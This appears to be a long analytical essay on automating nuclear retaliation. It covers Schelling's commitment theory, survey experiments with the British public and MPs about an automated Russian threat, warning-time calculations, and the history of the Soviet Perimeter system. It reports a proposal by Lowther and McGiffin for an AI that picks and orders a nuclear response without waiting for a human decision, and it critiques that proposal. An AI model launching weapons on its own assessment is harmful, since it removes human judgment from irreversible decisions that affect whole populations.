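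Removing the cancel button from an automated launch system does not make the commitment irreversible. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of a car cannot get it back, but a government that switches on such a system still owns the missiles and the power supply, and still employs the programmers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) acknowledge that people have to design and activate the system, and may be able to override it. Schelling explains that after a threat has failed, both sides would like to escape it, because it has lost its purpose and only the commitment remains. An enemy that expects the machine to wait an hour before firing may therefore reasonably count on someone in the other government to find a way to stop it.

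The government also has good reason to cheat, because its ideal machine is one that the enemy believes nobody can stop but that the leader can stop with a hidden switch. The enemy can work this out. In the earlier example, suppose the invader thought there was an even chance that the machine had a hidden switch, and was sure that the leader would use it. The invader would then need to be about 10% confident that the machine existed, instead of 4.8%, to decide not to invade.

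Removing the leader's discretion also means deciding in advance what will trigger the attack. Schelling argues that if a threat has vague limits, the enemy will expect both sides to look for an interpretation that avoids disaster. The threat must therefore refer to visible acts and not to intentions, even if the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. Kahn's trigger, five nuclear explosions, would be easy to detect. It would be much harder to write a rule for "intervention" that covers troops but not weapons shipments, advisers or a naval patrol. Whatever the rule, Schelling notes that an opponent may be able to proceed in steps too small to trigger the response. A human leader could decide to respond anyway, but a machine would do nothing until someone changed its rule.

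### Proving that the machine exists

The state also has to persuade the enemy that its machine exists. *The Art of Commitment* recounts how, in 1959, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated the last word. Schelling suspected that Khrushchev had no missiles that could reach Washington at the time. He accepted that the performance might have frightened somebody, but thought a country spending $50 billion a year on defence should be able to buy something more convincing.

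Better proof that a commitment is real would also help the enemy defeat it, a dilemma Schelling describes. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to software, arguing that a state is very unlikely to share its launch system's source code because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if the state published the code, outsiders couldn't tell whether the missiles were running it. A public demonstration of the sensors would show the enemy what to destroy or deceive.

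Schwartz and Horowitz think an enemy could still find reasons to believe the claim. Spies and intercepted messages might support it. A leader who announced the system publicly would lose face if caught lying. The claim would also be more plausible from an autocrat known to distrust his generals, or from a government that is losing a war and ready to gamble. All this evidence is indirect, and some of it is easy to fake. A bluffing government could announce the system and let foreign spies find misleading documents.

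Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that states would have an incentive to bluff, because a bluff could bring the benefits of automation without its risks. That incentive might be strong. If a one-in-twenty chance that such a machine exists is enough to prevent an invasion, it would be rational to take a government's claim to have one seriously even if nineteen out of every twenty governments making that claim were lying.

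This weakens the argument as a reason to build the machine. A government that only claims to have one can deter its enemy without the danger of a false alarm. If the enemy challenges it anyway, the government can choose not to respond, although its next claim would be less believable. But the more governments bluff, the less believable all such claims become. Once enemies stop believing them, a government that still wants to deter in this way has to build the machine and find a way to show that it is real.

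## Do the targets of automated threats believe them?

Apart from boasts such as Khrushchev's, governments have almost never threatened each other with an automated nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) therefore used survey experiments in *Delegating Destruction*. They described a crisis to people in Britain, varied whether a human or a computer controlled the nuclear threat, and asked how Britain should respond.

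They ran the experiment with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) that October. They preregistered all three studies, recording their predictions before collecting any answers. This makes it harder to present a pattern found afterwards as one they had expected.

### A Russian invasion of Estonia

The imagined crisis is set in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another, and Britain leads the NATO force stationed there.

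Participants first read a version in which Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles or send strike aircraft at Russian forces in Estonia. He only hints at what he might do in response and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants also learn that Russian radar and satellites could detect either the missiles or the aircraft.

They then read a version with an explicit threat, in which Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the human-controlled version, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given this order to his military. In the automated version, Putin also announces that an AI system will launch the weapon if Russia's sensors detect the NATO attack, and the agencies confirm that the system is on. Each member of the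 public read either the human-controlled or the automated version, chosen at random. The MPs read both, in random order, because comparing each MP's two answers is more precise than comparing two small groups.

The wording in 2023 favoured the result that Schwartz and Horowitz expected. Participants who read the automated version learned that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision", which implied that Putin couldn't change his mind. The others learned that Putin would make it, which reminded them that he could. A real system might well have an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed both sentences for the 2024 studies, which made those studies a harder test of their prediction.

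Even with the revised wording, Putin makes an extra announcement in the automated version, and the intelligence agencies confirm that he has taken an extra step. Some participants may have reacted to how much he had done rather than to the automation, and might have reacted the same way if he had given field commanders authority to fire. A version with that kind of pre-delegation would have helped separate the effect of the extra step from the effect of automation.

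### What automation changed

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | 9 points lower |
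| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

In the 2023 study, automation made people more likely to believe the threat and less willing to defy it. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. But support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%, so automation seems to have strengthened opposition more than it reduced support. Part of the rise in strong opposition must have come from people who would not have supported the strikes anyway.

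The February 2024 study again found that people believed the automated threat more. They were also less willing to defy it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In an August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation raised belief by "over 13 percentage points" among more than 1,000 British citizens. That figure presumably comes from the February 2024 study, since the earlier sample was smaller. If so, removing the leading sentences did not weaken the effect on belief.

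The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether Putin or a computer was in control, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in fifty.

The apparent importance of automation depends on how one counts the MPs' answers, which ranged from strong support to strong opposition on a seven-point scale. If one counts only whether MPs expressed support, the automated threat lowered support by 13.3 percentage points compared with Putin's vague hint, and automation accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall. On the full scale, the average moved by 0.56 points, and automation accounts for only about a third of that change. A few MPs moving from mild support to neutrality can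 change the first measure a lot and the second only a little.

Threateners may gain most of their credibility simply by mentioning nuclear weapons. After Putin's hint in the 2023 study, 35% of the public thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, whether human-controlled or automated, 56% did. MPs' average estimate of the likelihood was 34% after the hint, 38.5% after the human-controlled threat and 39% after the automated one.

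### Why did the MPs back down?

In theory, automating a threat makes the target back down by making the threat more believable. Only the 2023 study clearly found both effects, and there the increase in belief explained only a little over a quarter of the increase in opposition to the strikes. Among the MPs, it explained essentially nothing.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. One is that the MPs' best guess of the risk was the same for both threats, but they were less sure of it for the automated one because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. An MP who is unsure of the risk may prefer to avoid it, since the loss from backing down over Estonia is limited and the loss from nuclear war might not be. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is wise to believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving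 could be infinite.

The comparison with Pascal does not explain the difference between the two threats. If nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, a 39% chance of it is enough reason to back down, no matter who controls the missiles. If the loss is finite, being less sure of the 39% shouldn't change the decision of someone who only weighs expected gains and losses. The explanation works only if people also dislike unknown odds more than known ones. Many people do, but the experiment did not measure how confident MPs were in their estimates, so it can't show that this was the reason.

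The other explanation is that MPs who want to back down may find it easier to justify this to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine than to yet another threat from Putin. This would help a threatener even if nobody in Parliament believed the machine was any more likely to fire. If this explanation is right, the advantage might fade once such threats became familiar. The experiment did not test this explanation either, and with only 117 MPs, the mismatch could be partly due to chance.

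The difference between the MPs and the public is a little surprising, because Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 pairs of experiments found that political elites generally respond the same way as ordinary citizens. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have understood nuclear deterrence better and had more faith in it, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

In the automated version, a machine will fire if it detects an attack, and intelligence agencies have confirmed that it is on. Yet the average MP put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at only 39%. They must have expected the machine to fail, expected somebody to stop it, or doubted the story. This fits the objection that an enemy will suspect a hidden switch.

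Still, a 39% risk is very high. By Schelling's formula, an MP who put the risk at 39% and supported the strikes anyway was acting as if nuclear punishment would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a successful defence of Estonia would be good. That is easier to understand if the MP thought giving way would destroy NATO's promise to every other member. When the target believes that much is at stake, a small increase in the threat's credibility will do little to change its decision.

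### Accidents and backlash

In the 2023 study, automation added over 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO respected Putin's line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of such an accident might help the threatener, because frightened people may want to back down.

But backing down makes sense only if it reduces the danger. People in the 2023 study thought automation made nuclear use about 12 points more likely if NATO crossed the line and about 13 points more likely if it didn't. On average, then, they thought crossing the line added no more risk under the automated threat than under the human one. Someone who compared the two options carefully would have had no new reason to obey Putin, and might have concluded that the machine had to be destroyed. The added opposition to the strikes may therefore have come more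 from general alarm than from the kind of calculation Schelling described. Alarm can still make a government back down, but less predictably.

The MPs put the risk of an accident at 26% for the human-controlled threat and 28% for the automated one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Schwartz and Horowitz think that MPs may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do first, and that leaders may therefore be slightly less reluctant to adopt such systems than some people assume. The result is weak evidence for this, because the MPs were judging a Russian system aimed at Britain and nobody asked whether they would want a British one.

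Schwartz and Horowitz also expected a backlash. They predicted that, compared with a human-controlled threat, an automated one would make people see Russia as more dangerous, increase support for military spending and reduce support for nuclear disarmament. The 2023 study found no significant difference on any of these. They think any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. They did not ask the MPs these questions, for lack of space.

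Explicit threats of both kinds increased alarm and support for military spending more than Putin's vague hint did, so this result doesn't show that automated threats have no political drawbacks. A leader who has already decided to make an explicit threat may lose little more by automating it, but one who would otherwise have only hinted also takes on the drawbacks of being explicit. These drawbacks come later than the benefits, since extra military spending takes years to have an effect while a crisis may be over in days. A leader who is mainly worried about surviving the crisis might not care about effects that far off.

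### From the survey to a real crisis

Participants in the experiment read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the machine exists, so the experiment doesn't address the problem of proving it. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to compare strong forms of the two threats, and they leave the effect of doubt to future research. The experiment therefore can't support the claim in their August article that a machine that is only possibly real might be enough.

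As a rough calculation, if the effect on belief is proportional to people's confidence that the machine exists, the 12-point effect falls to 6 points when they think there is an even chance that it exists, and to 0.6 points when they think the chance is one in twenty. The earlier example, in which a one-in-twenty chance was enough to prevent an invasion, assumed that a human leader would almost never retaliate. British participants thought Putin quite likely to carry out his threat himself, so automating it could not raise their estimate as much.

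It is also hard to know how well survey answers predict behaviour in a crisis. An MP filling in a survey faces no pressure from allies and has no responsibility for what happens next. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that public opinion constrains leaders, and cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. This is a reasonable defence of surveying the public, but a change in opinion is several steps away from a change in what NATO does. For example, if support in Parliament fell from 70% to 61%, the government would still have its majority.

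The choice of crisis matters too. Estonia's NATO membership, Britain's own nuclear weapons and Putin's earlier empty threats should have made participants harder to intimidate. But Russia inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union and has accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, and both facts make an automated threat from Moscow easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz consider this a fair test overall, but it gives little evidence of how people in, say, Seoul would respond to the same threat from North Korea.

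Other recent experiments are only indirectly relevant, because they ask people what they think of using such weapons, not how they would respond to being threatened with them. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with the American public on how a machine's degree of autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the machine and the blame that drone operators receive when a mistake kills civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, although Chinese participants supported the weapons more overall. This is a mildly encouraging sign that the British results may apply elsewhere, but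 the experiment measured support for the weapons, not fear of them.

Even if the nine-point effect on MPs were just as large in a real crisis, it would be a weak reason to build the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. Suppose, generously, that automation made NATO nine percentage points less likely to intervene, and that Russia counted intervention as a loss of 10 and nuclear war as a further loss of 100. The benefit would be 0.9, so automation would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.9 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war. The British public thought it would add over 13 points to the chance of accidental nuclear use alone.

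Russian leaders might trust their own engineers more than the British public does, and they might also be more desperate. If a leader expected NATO's intervention to remove him from power, and counted that as a loss of 100 instead of 10, he would accept up to 9 points of added risk for the same benefit.

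## Do short warning times push states to automate retaliation?

Even a government that doesn't want to frighten anybody might automate retaliation, because missiles could land before its leader has decided what to do. The strength of this reason depends on how many minutes the leader has and what the country would lose by waiting.

### Counting the minutes

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States. According to Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), a ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes from a land base and about 15 from a submarine. A hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might take six, they add. Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of American nuclear command, gives similar figures of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles launched from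 closer.

A lot has to happen in that time. Satellites pick up the heat of the launch, and a second kind of sensor has to confirm it. Officers confer to assess the warning and, if it looks real, confer again with the President and his senior advisers to prepare a response. The President picks a strike and proves his identity with codes on a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre then turns his choice into a short encrypted message, which the missile crews have to validate before they launch.

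Hays does not say how long each step takes, so the step times below are assumptions. They apply to a leader who wants to launch missiles from silos before the enemy's missiles arrive.

| Minutes | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile | Hypersonic cruise missile fired from nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| Detecting and confirming the launch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assessing it and gathering the conference | 3 | 3 | 3 |
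| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the leader to decide | 20 | 5 | None (4 minutes short) |

Two minutes for detection is optimistic, because a ground radar usually can't see a missile until it climbs above the horizon.

If software did the assessing and deciding instantly, detection and launch would still take seven minutes. With a human leader who needs five minutes to decide, the whole process takes 15. On these figures, automation makes a difference only against missiles that arrive between 7 and 15 minutes after launch. A person has time to decide if the flight is longer, and even an automated launch would come too late if it is shorter. The flight time of the submarine-launched missile in the table is at the top of this range, and a missile fired from closer to the coast would fall inside it.

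A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers between 500 and 600 kilometres in six minutes. Fired from the sea, it could reach Washington in that time, but not the American missile silos, which are much further inland. It therefore threatens the person who gives the launch order more than the weapons. A state could respond by launching faster or by making sure that somebody else can give the order. That second person would not have to decide within six minutes.

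### The case for an American "dead hand"

Lowther and McGiffin have both worked on nuclear weapons for the American government or armed forces. They fear that the President will soon have too little time to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. An enemy who noticed this might think a surprise attack could succeed.

Lowther and McGiffin propose that the President choose in advance which response should follow each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it. They stress that this goes well beyond a dead man's switch, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming missiles without having to wait for an explosion.

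Lowther and McGiffin offer three other options. The United States could build forces that can survive a first strike, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could place missiles near its enemies' borders, so that they have equally little warning time and agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin write that they care less about which option the United States chooses than that it deals with the shrinking warning time. But striking first and placing missiles near the enemy's borders would both give the enemy the same reason to automate. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer told Motherboard that the use of AI was alarming, but that it wasn't the worst thing in the article.

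They also think a narrow system that matches an attack to a prepared plan would be easier to build than one that learns, because nuclear war offers no chance to learn by repetition. They expect it to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree".

Within a month, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) disputed that there was any new time pressure. Russia's Avangard is a hypersonic glide vehicle, which rides up on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere. O'Brien points out that over a long route it is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives the President more time, although he would not know exactly where it was heading. Cruise missiles fired from off the coast could threaten Washington, but Soviet submarines could have fired them too.

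O'Brien seems to be right about long-range missiles. Lowther and McGiffin themselves date the 30-minute and 15-minute flight times to the beginning of the missile age. The bigger change is that some missiles have become harder to detect. Lowther and McGiffin emphasize stealthy cruise missiles that fly low and take roundabout routes, and they worry that an enemy would use these to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack. But software that launches when it detects an attack is no use against a missile that nobody detects, so a system that waits for an explosion would do better here.

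O'Brien's other objection is that the data may be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy has strong reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may attack the satellites and communication lines that supply the system. In a RAND scenario, a Russian satellite detects flares in the northern United States that might be missile launches, burning oil facilities or sunlight on clouds. Orbital debris then hits the satellite, and it stops transmitting. If programmers have the software treat a lost sensor as evidence of attack, debris could help start a war. If they have it ignore such losses, an enemy can blind the system before attacking. Human officers would face the same problem, but they could phone someone for more information.

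Field (2019) reports in *Strangelove redux* that the political scientist Michael Horowitz doubted the United States would build such a system. He reasoned that a country with a secure second-strike capability can tolerate some changes in speed because it will still be able to retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin point out that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one, but a faster launch would not stop the missiles already in the air. It could save the defender's own missiles and perhaps destroy some weapons the enemy had held in reserve. If enough of the defender's missiles would survive anyway, the gain is small compared with the risk of launching because of a false alarm.

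### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

Horowitz's argument works only if some weapons stay hidden. AI could expose them by combining satellite images, radar signals and other clues to track truck-mounted missile launchers. Geist and Lohn describe an American research project of the late 1980s with a similar aim, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment. Its software was supposed to use reconnaissance data to plan nuclear strikes on Soviet mobile launchers for B-2 bomber crews to carry out, but the technology of the time was not good enough.

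An attacker who finds a mobile launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can move while the missile is in flight. If the attacker knows exactly where the launcher is when the missile is fired, and the launcher then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, after ten minutes it could be anywhere within nearly 7 kilometres of that point, an area of about 140 square kilometres. After three minutes it could be up to 2 kilometres away, within an area of about 13 square kilometres. The area the attacker has to cover grows with the square of the flight time.

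Geist and Lohn report a RAND calculation of how many warheads this would take:

| Weapon | Warheads needed for one mobile launcher |
|---|---|
| W88 (475 kilotons), submarine-launched, ten-minute flight | 3 |
| W76 (100 kilotons), submarine-launched | 5 |
| Nuclear cruise missile (30 or 200 kilotons), fired from close by | 1 or 2 |

If the weapons needed only a few minutes to reach their targets, even conventional ones might be enough to destroy mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn consider this especially destabilising, because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a nuclear threat. The calculation comes from unpublished research, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions, such as how fast the launchers move.

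An attacker would also have to find nearly all the launchers at once. If AI could locate each of 50 launchers with 95% reliability, and the errors were independent, the chance of locating all 50 would be about 8%. On average, two or three would escape. For an even chance of finding all 50, the attacker would need to locate each one with 98.6% reliability. An attack with W88s would also need 150 warheads, all arriving before the launchers moved too far.

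AI alone would not make mobile missiles obsolete. An attacker would also need weapons close to the launchers, and Geist and Lohn expect any chance to use them would last only minutes. But the state that owns the launchers cannot know how well the enemy's software works. If it sees cruise missiles gathering near its border, it may think it must fire its own missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn therefore argue that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works.

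Specialists at RAND's San Francisco workshop disagreed about how well AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that it could track and target them. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one program learns to produce fakes that fool another, thought states could use similar tricks to hide their launchers. Participants in the Arlington workshop preferred to attack the sensors and communications the AI would depend on. These countermeasures are probably easier to prepare than a reliable system for launching in three minutes. Geist and Lohn also suggest a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to attacking retaliatory forces a certain distance away.

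### Which states have to hurry?

Suppose a country has 40 missiles in silos and 20 on submarines at sea. A surprise attack destroys 36 of those in silos and none at sea, so 24 survive. If there is an even chance that the attack also kills the only person who can order retaliation, the country can use 12 missiles on average. Authorizing a deputy elsewhere, with an independent 80% chance of surviving, raises the chance that somebody can give the order to 90% and the average to nearly 22.

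A second country keeps all 60 missiles in silos and loses 54. Adding a deputy raises its average retaliation from 3 missiles to 5.4, which is still less than a tenth of its force. This country has a much stronger reason to launch on warning, and therefore to worry about how quickly it can launch. It could put some missiles on submarines, but that takes years, and software may look like a quicker fix.

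The pressure to automate retaliation depends on which part of a country's forces is vulnerable. If the weapons will survive an attack but the leader may not, the country needs a way for others to order retaliation. If the weapons are vulnerable, it needs to protect them better or launch them faster. A country with few weapons, on known bases and under a single leader, has both problems.

Submarines remove the need to hurry only if the government trusts them. Russia has missile submarines, yet in 2018 it was still moving towards launching during an attack. Russian military writers were then arguing fiercely about how vulnerable their forces were, and Geist and Lohn think these writers tended to assume the worst about American capabilities. This suggests that the number of missiles that would survive an attack doesn't settle whether a state feels it must hurry. Russian generals may also know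 of weaknesses in their submarine force that outsiders don't.

The United States does not publicly commit to launching at any particular point in an attack. According to Hays, its plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and waiting until the whole attack is over. It keeps the balance among these options secret so that an enemy cannot plan around it.

### Other ways to gain time

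Making weapons mobile is the most direct way to avoid having to launch them quickly, but Lowther and McGiffin admit that it would mean a radical change to American plans. Mobile weapons would also become more vulnerable if tracking improved. Submarines don't have to launch quickly either and are probably harder to find, although Geist and Lohn think AI could help find them too.

Weapons that survive an attack still need a launch order. The United States can send one by satellite, by ordinary radio and from aircraft that trail long antennas to send very low frequency signals to submarines underwater. O'Brien recommends more mobile command posts and spare equipment. He also suggests that the next Air Force One, the President's aircraft, be able to refuel in flight so the President could stay in the air for hours longer. None of this requires a machine to make decisions, and O'Brien considers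 it affordable and well understood.

A country can also plan for its leader's death. Every British prime minister writes "letters of last resort", sealed instructions for the captains of Britain's missile submarines in case an attack destroys all communication with home. O'Brien thinks the United States could do the same, though Hays knows of no public evidence that it does. Such a letter is a little like a computer program, since the prime minister makes the choice in advance and may be dead when it takes effect. But the captain still has to decide whether Britain has really been destroyed, and can take days to do so.

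Pre-delegation gives officers more discretion and allows a faster response. It can work against a missile that arrives in six minutes, because a commander hundreds of kilometres from the capital would still have authority to respond. But it also lets more people start a nuclear war, and some of them may be cut off from good information, though officers like Petrov have doubted false alarms before.

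AI could also give people more time to decide. Hays suggests that if it made warnings clearer, more decision-makers could confer for longer. Suppose that in peacetime the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system produces a convincing false alarm on one day in 100,000. An alarm would then be real only about 9% of the time. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm would be real half the time, which is still far too unreliable to justify launching missiles. If the extra minutes allowed an independent check that caught nine out of ten of the remaining false alarms, the figure would rise to 91%.

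If the chance of attack rose to one in a thousand each day in a crisis, and false alarms stayed as rare as before, even the original system's alarms would be real 99% of the time. This is the strongest argument for trusting a machine. But false alarms may become more common, because an enemy may be feeding the sensors bad data and both sides are moving their forces.

Better intelligence before a launch could give leaders far more time to decide than faster software after it. O'Brien gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962, American intelligence photographed it at a naval base where the Soviets stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. Software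 that connected the photographs in time could have given the President days to consider the danger.

Still, better warning can tempt a government to act early. Lowther and McGiffin discuss better warning as part of a policy of striking first. Geist and Lohn worry that an aggressor confident it could predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

### What governments chose in the Cold War

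For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles pointed at each other and would have had little time to respond to an attack. If short warning times alone were enough to make states automate retaliation, at least one of them would probably have done so.

The United States relied on people rather than automation. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave a small number of senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him in time. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of these instructions, which remained secret for decades. Hays describes the present rule as forbidding any use without explicit presidential authorisation, but detailed arrangements for the President's death would be secret, so the public record can't show whether anyone still has advance authority.

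The Soviet Union's ordinary launch procedure depended partly on machines. As *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains, the leader could not issue launch codes until the early warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal, which radar normally had to confirm. For a first strike, the central command post would have had to create that signal by hand, on the orders of both the leader and the defence minister, so the procedure also prevented the leader from starting a nuclear war alone.

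Soviet leaders still feared a decapitation strike, and Perimeter was their answer to it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates its entry into service to 1985, drawing on an article in the magazine Wired. Pieced together from several accounts, it worked roughly like this:

1. The leadership switched the system on in a crisis. Until then it lay dormant.
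2. Seismic and other sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could, and a set time passed without further signs of attack, it shut down.
4. If the line was dead, authority to launch passed to officers in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers chose to act, they launched command rockets, which flew over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, transmitting the launch order and codes.
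6. Missiles in silos could then launch automatically, without their local crews.

The set time was probably between 15 minutes and an hour, according to HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a radio hobbyists' page that repeats the Wired account. The source is weak, but if it is even roughly right, Perimeter was slow. It waited for incoming missiles to land and then checked whether anyone in charge was still alive. Lowther and McGiffin's system would launch earlier and on less evidence.

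Two former Soviet officials told Wired that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. They said a leader who knew retaliation was guaranteed would feel less need to launch early on an uncertain warning (quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). Insiders have a motive to describe their doomsday system as a safety measure, but the secrecy around Perimeter fits their account. The system became public only in about 1993, and a state that wanted to frighten its enemy with an automatic response would have announced it.

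Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version. Once someone switched it on, it would have launched the command rockets by itself unless a human ordered it to stop within a certain time. They rejected it, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, partly because they feared that nobody could stop it once it had started. Geist and Lohn also report that the Soviet Union considered such a system and apparently turned it down.

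At least one insider's account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the automatic version was rejected. Rijmenants (2010) describes a 1995 interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former Soviet official who advised the party leadership on the defence industry. In it, "Dead Hand" is one of two triggers for the command rockets, which suggests that it existed. Some of the confusion may come from the name, which some writers use only for the rejected automatic version and others use for Perimeter as a whole. Kataev could have meant the sensors that passed authority to the bunker, or he could have known about something the other accounts missed.

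Writers also disagree about who was in the bunker. Field mentions three officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Wired, mentions a single man. Geist and Lohn write that authority passed to field commanders. The number matters because three officers can argue with each other.

The evidence is weaker than the number of accounts suggests, because they share a source. Wired based its article on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* relies on his writing and a few other works. It also warns that there is almost no information about Russian nuclear command. I think it is more likely that the automatic version was rejected, since the accounts of its rejection give a specific and believable reason, but a document from the archives could still show otherwise.

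If the story is true, the pressure led the Soviet Union to automate retaliation only in part. Machines would have checked whether the conditions for retaliation existed, passed on the order and fired some of the missiles, but with a person between the check and the order. This may have been safer than trusting the officers to judge for themselves whether Moscow had been destroyed.

Perimeter probably still exists. Lowther and McGiffin cite an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general who commanded Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, in which he said that the system was working and had been improved. Geist and Lohn note that Russian state media have repeatedly claimed it uses some kind of AI. We can't tell from either claim whether the officers are still part of the system. Yesin and state media both have reasons to make Russia's retaliation sound certain, and "AI" could mean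 anything from a modern neural network to the old rules for combining sensor readings.

### A torpedo that takes days

The Status-6 torpedo, or Poseidon, is another Russian response to the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Russian television showed a briefing slide about it in November 2015, in a leak that most Western observers thought was deliberate. The slide described a nuclear-powered torpedo with a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and a speed of up to 185 kilometres an hour.

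At the 100 kilometres an hour that Geist and Lohn consider likely, the weapon would take more than four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, and even at top speed it would take more than two. A government worried mainly about a 15-minute warning would have little use for it. Its advantage is that it avoids missile defences. O'Brien notes that it could reach ports and coastal cities but not command centres far inland.

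Status-6 has to steer itself because radio signals travel badly underwater, but a person would still decide to launch it. Poor radio contact could also make it hard to call back, so a leader who launched it and agreed to a ceasefire the next day might have no reliable way to stop it.

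## What does advanced AI add to the temptation?

Soviet planners could have made Perimeter fully automatic without advanced AI, by using a simple rule to turn signals from its seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors into a launch order. Nuclear-armed states have been able to automate launch decisions this way for about forty years, so advanced AI adds to the temptation only if it changes what they would gain or risk by doing so.

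Automation benefits a state only if the gain from fewer challenges outweighs the added risk of war. AI does not make nuclear war less ruinous, but it could make the gain outweigh the risk by reducing false alarms, extending the threat to smaller challenges, or making the enemy more likely to believe that the machine exists.

### Fewer false alarms

Engineers are already trying to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the United States Space Force to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect the odd readings of a failing sensor. This software can be trained on real launches, because countries test missiles and launch satellites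 every year.

In the earlier example, the machine's owner could accept half a percentage point of added war risk from mistakes. If AI reduced the annual chance of a mistaken launch from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the accumulated risk would reach that limit after fifty years instead of five.

This might persuade a government that was already close to automating. But even a perfect detector would not reduce the other 5.5 points of added risk in that example, because they come from a machine that correctly detects a challenge and starts a war over it.

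Agahi also points out that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which depends on the political and military situation. Software that only compared heat signatures could not have reasoned, as Petrov did, that five missiles were too few for a real attack.

### Subtler triggers

Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions, but the credibility argument applies better to smaller challenges, such as a blockade of an ally or a limited incursion across a border. A seismometer can't detect these, but software that combined satellite images, radar tracks, shipping data and intercepted messages might. It might also recognise an intervention that an enemy had split into small steps, each too minor to trigger a fixed rule.

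Many harmless events look like the start of a blockade, but very few look like a nuclear explosion. The table is based on the assumption that software wrongly fires at one lookalike event in a thousand. The numbers of events are invented for illustration.

| Trigger | Lookalike events | Chance of a mistaken launch each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion on home soil | 1 every ten years | 0.01% |
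| Incoming missiles | 5 a year | 0.5% |
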